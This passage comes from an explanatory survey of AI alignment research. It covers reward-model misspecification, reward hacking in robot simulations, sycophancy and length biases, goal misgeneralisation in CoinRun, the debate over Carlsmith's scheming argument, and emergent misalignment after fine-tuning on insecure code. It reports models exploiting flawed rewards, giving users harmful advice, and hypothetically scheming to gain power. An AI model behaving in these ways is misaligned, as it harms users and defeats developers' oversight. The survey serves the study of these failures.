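$P(w)$ is how plausible the candidate was before Alice wrote anything. $\tilde Z(w)$ adds up the top line for every reward she could have written, so that a candidate doesn't become more probable just by assigning high reward to all behaviour. Calculating it exactly would require solving a planning problem for each of those rewards, so the researchers approximate it.

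Alice's maps have no lava, so the amount of lava in $\tilde\phi$ would be zero whatever reward she wrote. Her written reward is therefore equally probable whether the true lava weight is −10, 0 or 10. A literal robot treats the missing penalty as permission to cross lava, but this robot infers nothing about lava from its absence.

If the three lava weights are equally likely, they average zero, so a robot that maximises the average reward drives straight through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the path whose worst-case reward is highest across the weights it considers possible. Crossing one square of lava could lower the reward by 10, so the robot prefers a detour that lowers it by 2.

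The same reasoning helps with features that always occur together in training. In another version, the robot has two terrain sensors that always agree on Alice's maps. On the new map, one sensor reads lava as grass and the other reads it as the target. The robot can't tell which sensor Alice's reward should rely on, so it heads for a target that both sensors recognise. The earlier table shows why. An item with both features scores 1 under all three pairs of weights, but an item with only a name can score as low as 0, and one that would only be missed can score as low as −2.

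### What the method assumes about features

In these simulations, robots that used the method entered lava much less often than robots that took the reward literally. But both versions gave the robot convenient features, and the first included an indicator for lava. The researchers also tried 50 raw measurements per square, none of which stood for lava. The robot still avoided lava fairly well when Alice's reward was a weighted sum of these measurements, because lava looked different in ways her maps had never tested.

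The results were much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target and the reward used only the labels. The classifier was likely to label at least one lava square as a target, and a reward that depends only on the label gives that square the same value as a real target.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) describes a similar loss in models that predict risks. A lender may mind a default more than a lost customer and build this preference into a model's training. This preference, combined with the usual techniques for keeping a model simple, can pull high-risk and low-risk applicants towards the same score, and then no cut-off can separate them. Gans shows that, under certain conditions, training the model to give accurate probabilities and applying the preference afterwards is better. He makes an exception for users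 who would struggle to turn probabilities into good decisions.

Inverse reward design also requires the candidate rewards to include the true one, or something close to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if their robot represented terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of the three would match what Alice wants. A household robot that records only names and drawers has the same problem. It could consider every possible pair of weights, plan for the worst of them, and still treat the drawing exactly like the flyer.

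Caution also has a drawback, because the robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava. The researchers expect that asking the designer about unfamiliar things will be essential, which a later section covers. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) reduces the ambiguity by having the designer write a separate reward for each of several environments, then combining these rewards as evidence about a single intended reward. This would help with lava only if one of the environments contained it.

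### Learning the reward from comparisons

Developers of language models rarely write down weights. They usually train a *reward model*, a network that scores answers, on records of which of two answers people preferred. The standard assumption about these choices is the *Bradley-Terry model* of 1952. It is the previous section's formula for comparisons with random errors, with $\beta = 1$ and the scores $r$ of two answers in place of total rewards. The probability that someone prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ can then be written as

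$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

Training adjusts $r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, not what produced it. If the better answers in the data are both more accurate and longer, a model that gives two extra points for accuracy fits as well as one that gives two extra points for length. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, note that a rater may weigh helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity, but the reward model receives only a record of which answer won.

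### A spoon behind the head

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of how causal confusion affects learned rewards. *Causal confusion* means that a learner mistakes a property that merely accompanied the preferred cases for the one that caused the preference. The study used three simulated tasks in which a robot arm reaches for a target, feeds a person with a spoon, or scratches an itch on a person's arm.

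Each task had a known true reward. A program generated behaviour of varying quality and used the true reward to produce 52,326 comparisons, so the preferences contained no human error. The researchers trained a small network on these comparisons to learn a reward, and tested it on 1,770 comparisons not used in training. They then trained one robot with the learned reward and another with the true one.

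| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success when trained on learned reward | Success when trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. Faster movement was associated with slightly higher reward in the training data, and the learned reward included a small bonus for speed. Spinning produced speeds far beyond anything in the data, so the bonus became large. Under the learned reward, the spinning arm averaged 45.0 and the competent arm 3.4, which shows that the robot had optimised its reward successfully but the reward was wrong.

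The feeding robot moved the spoon past the person's mouth and behind the head. In nearly all the training attempts, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, where "closer to the mouth" and "less far in front of the mouth" give the same ranking. Behind the head, the distance in front of the mouth is negative, so the learned reward rated that position above feeding the person.

Removing irrelevant features, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching robot. It did little for feeding, because distance from the mouth is a relevant feature and the network had learned the wrong version of it. Hiding the food, also a relevant feature, from the reward model cut the feeding robot's success from 97.3% to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth without keeping the food on it. The reward model needed to observe the food to learn what the preferences were about, even though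 a robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing it.

For the scratching task, neither more data nor a bigger network was enough, even though the network had all the necessary information. Performance improved greatly when the researchers added a feature recording whether the robot had scratched the itch. The network apparently couldn't derive that feature from contact positions and forces, so in practice it was missing.

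Accuracy on new comparisons did not reliably predict these problems. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy produced robots that performed worse than those from models with 98.5%. The new comparisons came from the same kind of behaviour as the old ones, so they contained few of the cases that would have exposed the error. The networks were small and the tasks simple, but developers still commonly judge reward models by their accuracy on comparisons.

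### Length, hedging and flattery

The reward models used for language models are much larger, and they start from networks already trained on a great deal of text. Their final step is often still a weighted sum of features, but the network learns those features instead of a person listing them. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of these reward models, including the one that led a major leaderboard.

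To test for length, Fein and colleagues took school mathematics questions and produced a concise correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length, and a correct answer padded to an average of 477 words, nearly three times as long. A reward model that scores correctness should choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often, padded or not. The oldest of the five models did no better than chance on answers of normal length but usually chose the padded correct answer. Several newer models did the opposite, choosing the wrong answer more often when the correct one was padded. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected it. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also finds that standard reward models give markedly lower scores to longer answers in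 mathematics.

All five models also penalised hedging. They scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", although the hedged version is less misleading. Hedging a correct answer reduced their accuracy by 22.6% on average.

Fein and colleagues tried to remove these biases without retraining. For length, they recorded a reward model's internal activity on verbose and on concise answers and subtracted one average from the other. They scaled the difference to norm 1 to get a direction $p$, then replaced each pattern of activity $h$ with $h - (p^\top h)\,p$, which has no component in that direction. This method substantially reduced the biases involving length, hedging and answer order, with little effect on accuracy elsewhere. It didn't work well for *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them, or for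 a bias toward the style of particular language models. Those biases seem to depend on context in ways that a single direction can't capture.

Removing one feature from the reward can also shift its weight to other features. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that this happens when several irrelevant features are correlated with one another and each carries some information about quality. If developers penalise length, training the language model against the corrected reward may instead produce more flattery or more confident wording, which the paper identifies as the likeliest substitutes.

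Researchers can have trouble separating such features even when they are only measuring them. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, found that longer responses had somewhat higher sycophancy scores. Across 1,200 responses, the rank correlation was 0.18, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Among responses to users who appealed to authority, it was 0.55. Length may have influenced the judges who scored the responses, or praise may simply take more words. But when users sought validation for their egos, the correlation was −0.16 because the most sycophantic responses were short and effusive, which counts against blaming length alone. The audit does not settle why length and sycophancy scores are related, and it recommends a study that keeps length fixed.

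One response is to return to a list of features that people can read. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) builds rewards from a rubric with an adjustable weight on each item. It fitted the weights to preferences from Gemma, a Google language model instructed to judge answers by Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive. Because the weight was visible, the researchers could identify the problem and correct it. Increasing the penalty made the scores depend much less on whether users said they liked or disliked the same piece of work.

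The paper adds that a reward model has less opportunity to learn a bias if the rubric leaves out the information the bias depends on. This is an advantage of a short list, but the same omission can hide something people value, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model shows.

Oprea and Bâra instead gave ten reward models four extra features: the answer's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and how close in meaning it was to the prompt. On a standard measure of how well a model separates preferred from rejected answers, where 0.5 is chance, the added features raised scores from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84. But the test answers came from the same dataset as the training answers, so if the raters were biased toward long answers, a model that learned this bias would score higher on the test too.

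### Asking several reward models

If the data don't determine the weights, reward models trained separately on the same data may learn different weights, and differences between their scores could serve as a warning. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same comparisons with identical settings. The ten models gave widely varying scores to the same answer about who created Superman.

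Some of this variation may be harmless. The Bradley-Terry model determines only the differences between scores, so two reward models could score every answer differently and still produce the same rankings. The variation matters if the models differ on which answer scores higher or by how much.

Banerjee and colleagues use the disagreement to make training more cautious. If $\hat R$ is the average score of an answer, $\sigma^2$ is the variance among the models, and $\pi_0$ is the probability that the original language model gives the answer, their method aims for a new probability of

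$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\hat R(x,y)}{\beta\,\sigma^2(x,y)}\right),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, and $\beta$ here controls how far the language model may move from its starting point. Suppose two answers are equally likely at first and $\beta = 1$. One has an average score of 2 with a variance of 4, and the other a score of 1 with a variance of 1. The exponents are 0.5 and 1, so the second answer gets a probability of about 62%. If the method ignored the variance, the first would get about 73%.

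In a simulation with three possible answers, training that ignored the variance did worse than random choice 39% of the time, while the cautious method, which used the variance, did so only 0.15% of the time. With real language models, the cautious method gave more consistent results across repeated training runs. The researchers had no direct measure of true quality in those runs, so they used other models' scores instead.

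Their theory assumes that the scores are correct on average and that errors on different answers are independent. A shared bias breaks that assumption. If three reward models learn the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −2) from the earlier table, they score the child's drawing 0, 1 and −2, and the spread is a useful warning. If all three learn (1, 0), because names are easier to detect than sentimental value, they all score it 0, and there is no spread to serve as a warning. Training ten models on the same data with the same settings makes such agreement quite likely. Oprea and Bâra, citing earlier work, report that ensembles make reward models more robust but leave blind spots that a language model can exploit. Fein and colleagues add that averaging can't identify and remove a particular irrelevant feature.

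### Looking for unstable features inside the network

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network used to split a network's internal activity into features. It rewrites each pattern of activity as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then approximately reconstructs the original from the list. Researchers hope that each number corresponds to one recognisable property of the text.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) applies this tool to four reward models. The researchers started with comparisons each model got right and altered the answers until its preference flipped. In one method, a language model reworded the most influential words while keeping the meaning. Another method added a sentence to each answer, such as one warning that the better answer may be harmful and one stating that the worse answer is helpful and safe. One reward model preferred the correct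 date for the signing of the Declaration of Independence until the added sentences reversed its preference.

The study counts both alterations as leaving the substance of the answers unchanged. This is fair for rewording, but a person might reasonably trust an answer less if it came with a warning. Some flips caused by the added sentences may therefore be less irrational than they look.

The autoencoder's features made altered answers much easier to detect. In one of the strongest reward models, a classifier using the raw internal activity identified rewording 50.9% of the time on questions about harmful behaviour, about the same as guessing. With the autoencoder's features, it was right 94.6% of the time.

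Repair was harder. One method, feature steering, suppresses the features that the alterations activated most. The other uses all the features to learn a correction to the score. The table gives results for the same reward model and questions.

| Repair | Alteration | Flipped comparisons put right | Unaltered comparisons still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature steering | rewording | 29.5% | 85.8% |
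| Feature steering | added sentences | 25.2% | 83.9% |
| Learned correction | rewording | 20.5% | 93.8% |
| Learned correction | added sentences | 81.3% | 96.1% |

Without any repair, the last two columns would be 0% and 100%, because the researchers used only comparisons that the model had got right and that the alteration had flipped. The figures therefore don't measure how often ordinary rewording changes a reward model's preference. Across all four models and two datasets, the learned correction repaired 81% to 100% of the flips caused by added sentences, but 20.5% to 82.1% of those caused by rewording. Steering sometimes did serious damage elsewhere, reducing one model's accuracy on a general benchmark from 83% to about 60%.

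An added sentence probably activates a few distinctive features, while rewording spreads small changes across many. Both repairs also need examples of original and altered answers. The paper reports that its detector still has an advantage on unfamiliar versions of the same alterations. But someone first has to suspect that a property is irrelevant and collect answers in which it varies.

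## Which goal does a trained agent learn when several fit its training?

A robot that kept whatever lay in a drawer would have handled all six of its owner's original items correctly. Researchers have used a video game to find out which rule an agent learns when more than one fits its training.

### A coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game, CoinRun. A character starts at the far left of a level and a single coin lies at the far right, with obstacles in between. The level ends when the character hits an obstacle, gets the coin, or runs out of time after 1,000 steps. The coin is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so an agent can practise on a huge number of them and can't succeed by memorising a few.

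Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always in its usual place, then tested it on levels with the coin at random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. When it did get the coin, it seemed to have bumped into it on the way. Their paper, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, was published in 2022 under its better-known title, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

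Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training in *CoinRun* and measured how often this happens. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, only slightly more often than a crude program that moved right, sometimes jumping, which got it in 55.50%. The difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than from pursuing the coin. In one level the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

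Armstrong and one of his four co-authors worked for the company Aligned AI, and the paper presents a proprietary remedy, so they had some reason to make the ordinary agent look bad. Shah and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2022 with a neater check. They made the coin invisible, and the agent's average reward hardly changed, though an agent that navigated towards the coin should have done much worse.

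The remaining 41% of levels in Armstrong's test include some in which the agent died or got stuck. Koch and colleagues count these separately as failures of capability, so 41% is not the rate of goal misgeneralisation. The 59% is also a poor measure of success, because it includes lucky collisions.

Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin at a random position in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the training levels. The more often the coin moved in training, the less often the agent skipped it to reach the end, and even 2% brought a large improvement. Shah and colleagues found that moving the coin around within the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. So a modest number of training cases that distinguish two rules can determine which one an agent learns, provided that someone has thought of both.

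### What counts as a goal

Armstrong and colleagues give a compact definition. Let $R$ be the intended reward, $E$ the training environments, and $E'$ the new ones. Let $\pi$ be the trained policy and $\pi^R$ the policy that does best by $R$. The agent's goal has misgeneralised if there is another reward $R'$ such that

$$\pi|_{E} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{E} \approx \pi^{R}|_{E}, \quad\text{but}\quad \pi|_{E'} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{E'} \not\approx \pi^{R}|_{E'}.$$

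In CoinRun, $R$ rewards getting the coin and $R'$ rewards reaching the right-hand end. Both lead to the same behaviour in training but to different behaviour in the test.

Taken literally, the definition is too broad. Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd pairs showed that any behaviour is optimal under a reward given for exactly that behaviour, so an agent that freezes could count as pursuing the goal of freezing. Koch and colleagues therefore attribute a goal to an agent only if doing so helps predict its behaviour. This criterion doesn't require the network to contain a representation of the goal. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent still be capable of the intended task. They count it as capable if a little extra training or a better prompt would get it to do the task well, though they call this test provisional.

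Koch and colleagues later tried to calculate whether a path through a small grid is goal-directed. They compared how probable the path would be for something heading towards a particular square with how probable it would be for a simple device that responds in a fixed way to whatever is in front of it. The calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a scripted path to the goal's former location was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route. They concede that the calculation soon becomes unmanageable in larger environments.

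Even in CoinRun it isn't obvious which goal the agent learned. The agent has an *actor*, which chooses the moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, although the critic's estimate was highest just before it. "Go right" therefore describes the actor's goal, while "get to the wall" describes the critic's, even though both parts learned from the same levels and rewards and shared some of their layers.

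### A partner that leads the wrong way

The CoinRun agent had no sign during the test that it was doing anything wrong, but Shah and colleagues describe an agent that did. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every time, and it received a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. During training it often had a partner, a program that visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow the partner and remember the route.

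The researchers then gave the agent a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this partner too, was penalized repeatedly, and scored far worse than an agent moving at random. Its inputs included its past rewards, so it had evidence throughout that following was a mistake. But following a partner had never been a mistake during training, so the agent had not learned to use that evidence.

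Turning the agent's view upside down made it get stuck near the top of the map. This is a failure of capability, and it is less harmful than following the wrong partner. An agent that does nothing useful usually ends up with a reward of about 0 or 1, while the agent that followed the wrong partner kept all its skill and used it to collect penalties.

These are results of 2022 about agents trained in simple simulated worlds. They establish that goal misgeneralisation happens, but not how common it is.

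### Same score, different seed

Training starts from random weights and usually goes through the examples in a random order. A number called the *seed* fixes both. If only one rule fit the data well, changing the seed would make little difference to what the network learned.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, tested this on systems for recognising images, reading medical scans, processing language and making predictions from health records. They kept the data and the design fixed and varied arbitrary choices such as the random seed. Then they ran *stress tests* on the resulting models, such as comparing accuracy for different groups of people, using blurred images, or changing one detail of an input to see whether the output changed when it shouldn't. In every area they found models that scored about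 equally well on held-out data (examples of the same kind that weren't used in training) but differed on the stress tests.

The spread between models matters more here than their average score. When identically trained models fail in different ways, the training data must have been compatible with several rules, and an arbitrary choice helped determine which one each model learned. If the data were simply misleading about the real world, the models should all fail in the same way.

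In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) fine-tuned 100 copies of Google's language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of a final layer and the order of the training examples. They all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out sentences like those in training. But their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second. A rule based on shared words works for most of the training examples, and some copies evidently relied on it much more than others.

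However, chance can't fully explain what happens in CoinRun. Three groups trained agents on it, and all three reported agents that run right, even though Shah and colleagues used a different learning algorithm and ten seeds. Something in how these agents learn favours running right.

### What tips the balance

Koch and colleagues suggest that a network is more likely to learn a substitute goal if it is simpler than the intended one, easier to predict from what the network observes, or rewarding more often. Their "keys and chests" game illustrates the last of these. The agent gets a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was nearly the right strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.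 Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it was carrying. A plausible explanation is that the agent encountered keys more often than it opened chests, which would make the value of keys easier to learn, but the researchers didn't test this by varying how often keys appeared.

They also suspected that the agent learned "go right" rather than "get the coin" because "go right" is such a simple rule for choosing moves. To see what happens without such a rule, they trained an agent to find a yellow gem placed at random in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow star and a red gem. It nearly always went for the star. Nothing in its training favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from how the network learns.

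Networks can rely so strongly on a simple feature that they ignore a harder one, a tendency researchers call *simplicity bias*. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Harshay Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made images by joining a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. In training, a zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to classify the image. When the researchers scrambled the pairing in the test, the networks' accuracy at telling cars from trucks fell to about chance. Networks trained on the photographs alone learn that task well, but these networks didn't need to learn it because the digit was enough to classify the training images.

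The simplicity bias depends partly on how a network is built, so it shouldn't be treated as a law of learning. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trace much of it to the *activation function* that each unit in a network applies to its input. They used a program to search for better activation functions for particular tasks. On several tasks, including some designed so that a network could easily learn a wrong rule, the search found functions that favour more complex rules and perform better. On ordinary image tasks, it found functions very close to the standard choice. Designers can therefore change the bias, but they need to know whether a task calls for simpler or more complex rules.

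A *shortcut* is an easy rule that works in training because of an incidental feature. Shah and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. In another study, researchers trained a network to tell wolves from huskies using pictures in which every wolf had snow around it, and the network learned to detect snow.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish cues that a model needs for the best possible training score from cues it could do without. Some skin-cancer images have surgical ink around lesions that worried a doctor. The doctor may have known things about the patient that the photograph doesn't show, so using the ink improves a model's predictions on those images, and the best possible training score requires it. A better optimiser, or more data of the same kind, therefore can't stop a model from using the ink.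 The snow is different because the animal is visible and would be enough for the prediction. A different seed or architecture might therefore lead to a model that relies on the animal.

Which features a pretrained network learns to use easily depends on what it learned before. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) measured how easily they could extract various features from language models before fine-tuning. They found that they could predict how much a fine-tuned model relied on a feature from how easy it had been to extract and how closely it went with the right answer in the fine-tuning data. Models needed more evidence to rely on a feature that was hard to extract.

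Earlier training can therefore help, but it doesn't always determine which rule a model learns. Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues about sums such as $x + y - 3$. In each, the computer asked for the values of exactly two unknowns and then gave the answer. Gopher did well on new sums with one or three unknowns. But when given $6 + 2$, which has no unknowns, it tended to ask "What's 6?" before answering. It could do the arithmetic, and its instructions were to answer once it knew the values of all the variables. However, all ten examples also fitted the rule of asking at least one question first.

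### A lemma about ambiguous training

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general result about this situation in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They mainly ask whether developers can train a system to report its beliefs honestly, even about things the developers can't check. Suppose an agent learns to judge code from an engineer's labels, all of which are correct. It might learn to report whether the code works, or to report what the engineer would think. The two policies earn the same reward until the agent meets a bug too subtle for the engineer to spot.

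Let $U$ be the goal that training rewards, $\tilde U$ some other goal, and $S$ the set of training conditions. Training is *ambiguous* between $U$ and $\tilde U$ if exactly the same policies are optimal for both under every condition in $S$. $\tilde U$ *substantially diverges* from $U$ if, under some condition, every policy optimal for $\tilde U$ does very badly by $U$. The lemma also assumes that the training method may produce any agent whose behaviour is optimal for $U$ under every condition in $S$. Under this assumption, if training is ambiguous between $U$ and a substantially divergent $\tilde U$, the method may produce an agent whose goal misgeneralises.

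The proof only needs one example of such an agent. An agent that acts optimally for $\tilde U$ under all conditions is one, such as a CoinRun agent that is perfect at reaching the right-hand end. Because training is ambiguous, this agent is also optimal for $U$ throughout $S$, so by assumption the method may produce it. But under some condition outside $S$, it does very badly by $U$.

The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about the training method. Under the paper's formal definition, a method is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. This would include a method that produced the right-running agent once in a billion runs, as well as one that produced it every time. The lemma therefore doesn't show how likely misgeneralisation is, but it does rule out a guarantee based only on the agent's behaviour in training.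 For a guarantee, developers need to know something more, for example that their networks reliably learn to pursue coins rather than walls.

Friedl and colleagues also prove a stronger result for evaluators who make mistakes. If the agent can learn to predict those mistakes during training, every agent that performs optimally will sometimes give the answer the evaluator expects instead of the one it believes. The feedback favours the wrong rule, as it did for the hypothetical chatbot whose users were sometimes mistaken.

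The lemma needs an exact tie between the two goals. Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels breaks the tie between "get the coin" and "go right", so the lemma no longer applies to that pair. It still applies to "get the coin" and "get the coin, except in some kind of level that never came up". Real agents can also misgeneralise without an exact tie. Shah and colleagues trained agents in a small grid with apples, which increased the reward, monsters, which reduced it, and shields, which didn't affect it but protected the agent from monsters. Training games lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present, so collecting shields was useful. In games of 200 steps, the agents kept collecting shields after they had destroyed the monsters, and collected fewer apples as a result. The two goals weren't exactly tied, because even in training the agents were rewarded for apples and never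 for shields. Agents trained on games of 100 steps, which included stretches without monsters, didn't have this problem.

### Counting the goals that fit

We can't use the lemma to work out how likely an unintended goal is, but we might try counting goals instead. Many unintended goals fit any given training and few intended ones do, so it might seem that training will probably produce an unintended one.

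Joe Carlsmith discusses the best-known version in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He defines a *schemer* as an AI that performs well in training in order to gain power later. An AI that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn a high reward. But an AI with almost any long-term goal could have a reason to scheme, so there seem to be many more schemers than non-schemers that earn a high reward. Other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith puts more trust in a weaker, "hazy" version: because there seem to be so many ways to end up with a schemer, we should take the possibility seriously unless we have some reason to think that training avoids it.

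Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalise. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to do well on new inputs, while one that merely fits its training data can do anything on new inputs. Far more networks therefore fit the training data without generalising, and by the same reasoning we should expect training to produce one of them.

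This prediction fails badly. Suppose 1,000 new pictures each belong to one of ten categories. There are $10^{1000}$ ways to label them, and a labelling picked at random gets about 100 right, while ordinary trained networks get well over 900 right on easy image tasks. Giving every labelling equal weight makes the same unrealistic assumption as the no-free-lunch theorem.

Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should give every possibility equal probability when we have no reason to prefer one. The probabilities then depend on how we divide up the possibilities. In CoinRun, we could list "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" and give each a probability of one half. But the permeable wall showed that "get to the wall" and "keep going right" are different goals. If we list them separately, the probability of "get the coin" drops to a third, though the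 agent hasn't changed. Belrose and Pope also object to picturing a goal as a separate component that training fills with one item from a long list. The mismatch between the CoinRun agent's actor and its critic somewhat supports that objection.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who has defended arguments of this kind, replied that Belrose and Pope were counting the wrong things. Training adjusts a network's weights, so he argued that we should count settings of the weights, and some functions correspond to far more settings than others. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2019), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, found evidence that this makes a large difference. They gave random weights to a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs. There are $2^{128}$ possible functions of such inputs, so if all were equally common, even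 billions of random networks would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. But some functions came up repeatedly, and they tended to be simple. If we count settings of the weights, then, we should expect networks to generalise.

This supports counting as a method, but it doesn't provide the count that Carlsmith's conclusion needs, because nobody knows whether schemers take up more of the possible weight settings than systems with the intended goal. A schemer's goal might be simple, which would favour schemers, but the network would also need additional machinery to work out that it should behave well for now.

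Belrose and Pope's comparison also has a limit. The success of deep learning is good evidence that networks don't just memorise their training levels, because a network that did would fail on new levels of the same kind. But an agent that has learned to run right also succeeds on all of those new levels, as long as the coin stays at the end. Good generalisation is therefore no evidence that a network has learned the intended goal when another goal fits equally well.

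Belrose and Pope seem right that we can't infer how probable unintended goals are from how many there are. This undermines one argument that such goals are likely, but it doesn't show that they are unlikely. The experiments don't establish how probable they are either. Shah and colleagues point out that they and others designed many of their examples to make goals misgeneralise. They would like researchers to take the features that stayed constant during training, vary each one afterwards, and record what fraction cause the agent to pursue the wrong goal.

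## How far does narrow training of a language model spread?

The CoinRun agents learned only from CoinRun, whereas a language model is trained on an enormous amount of text before fine-tuning. Because of that earlier training, a few thousand fine-tuning examples on one subject can fit rules that apply far beyond that subject. The model may learn to do something new in one kind of situation, or change how it behaves nearly everywhere.

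### Insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on about 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reprints one example, a program that should fetch pages only from a company's own website. The check on the address contains a full stop that matches any character, so an outsider could get past it by registering an address with a hyphen in place of the full stop.

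The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence to make quick money, and argued for wiping out humanity. Betley's team named this *emergent misalignment*, meaning broad bad behaviour after further training on a narrow kind of bad example.

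How often a narrowly trained model gives misaligned answers depends on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley's team found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 that they had registered in advance. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how far the behaviour spreads, because the team could not have chosen those 48 questions for their results. In these tests, another language model usually scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish.

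The most informative part of the experiment is a control in which the researchers fine-tuned a model on the same flawed code, presented as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained this way still write insecure code about as often as those trained without the security-course framing, so they had learned the code just as well.

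Both versions used the same code, so something other than the code must have spread. The original examples fit both "write insecure code" and "harm the people who ask for help", and these two rules differ on any question that isn't about code. The course version doesn't fit the second rule, because someone preparing a security lesson wants flawed code.

The course version did not fully remove the problem. *Inoculation Prompting* also tested the course-trained models with a *system prompt* (text that developers put before a conversation) saying only that the user was teaching a cybersecurity class, and the models gave misaligned answers a small fraction of the time. The original model showed no misalignment with the same prompt, and the course-trained models showed none without it.

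### Old bird names and favourite teams

The effects of training on harmless examples can spread too. In another 2025 experiment, Betley, Jorio Cocola and colleagues trained a model to give outdated names for birds. According to the summary in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026), the model began to act as if it came from the nineteenth century in general. The rules "use nineteenth-century names for birds" and "answer as someone in the nineteenth century would" give the same answers as long as all the questions are about birds. People can easily see the connection between the two rules, at least once they know the result.

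Terry's own study shows how wrong such a guess can be. Terry fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an openly available Chinese model, on answers to the question "What's your favorite sports team?" One copy's training data had 99 answers naming teams from the American South, and the other's had 98 naming teams from coastal states. Terry expected the southern copy to become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal. Both copies and the original model then answered nine political questions on a scale from 0 to 9. Eight asked how much they supported a position, party or institution, and the ninth asked how big a problem climate change is.

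The two fine-tuned copies usually gave similar answers instead of splitting as expected, and neither leaned clearly left or right. Their answers supported the right to bear arms more than the original model's did, but also supported abortion. They still differed a good deal from the original model's answers. The original model almost always rated its support for gay marriage at 9, while both copies occasionally gave 1. For the US immigration enforcement agency, the original model gave 5, while both copies often gave 0.

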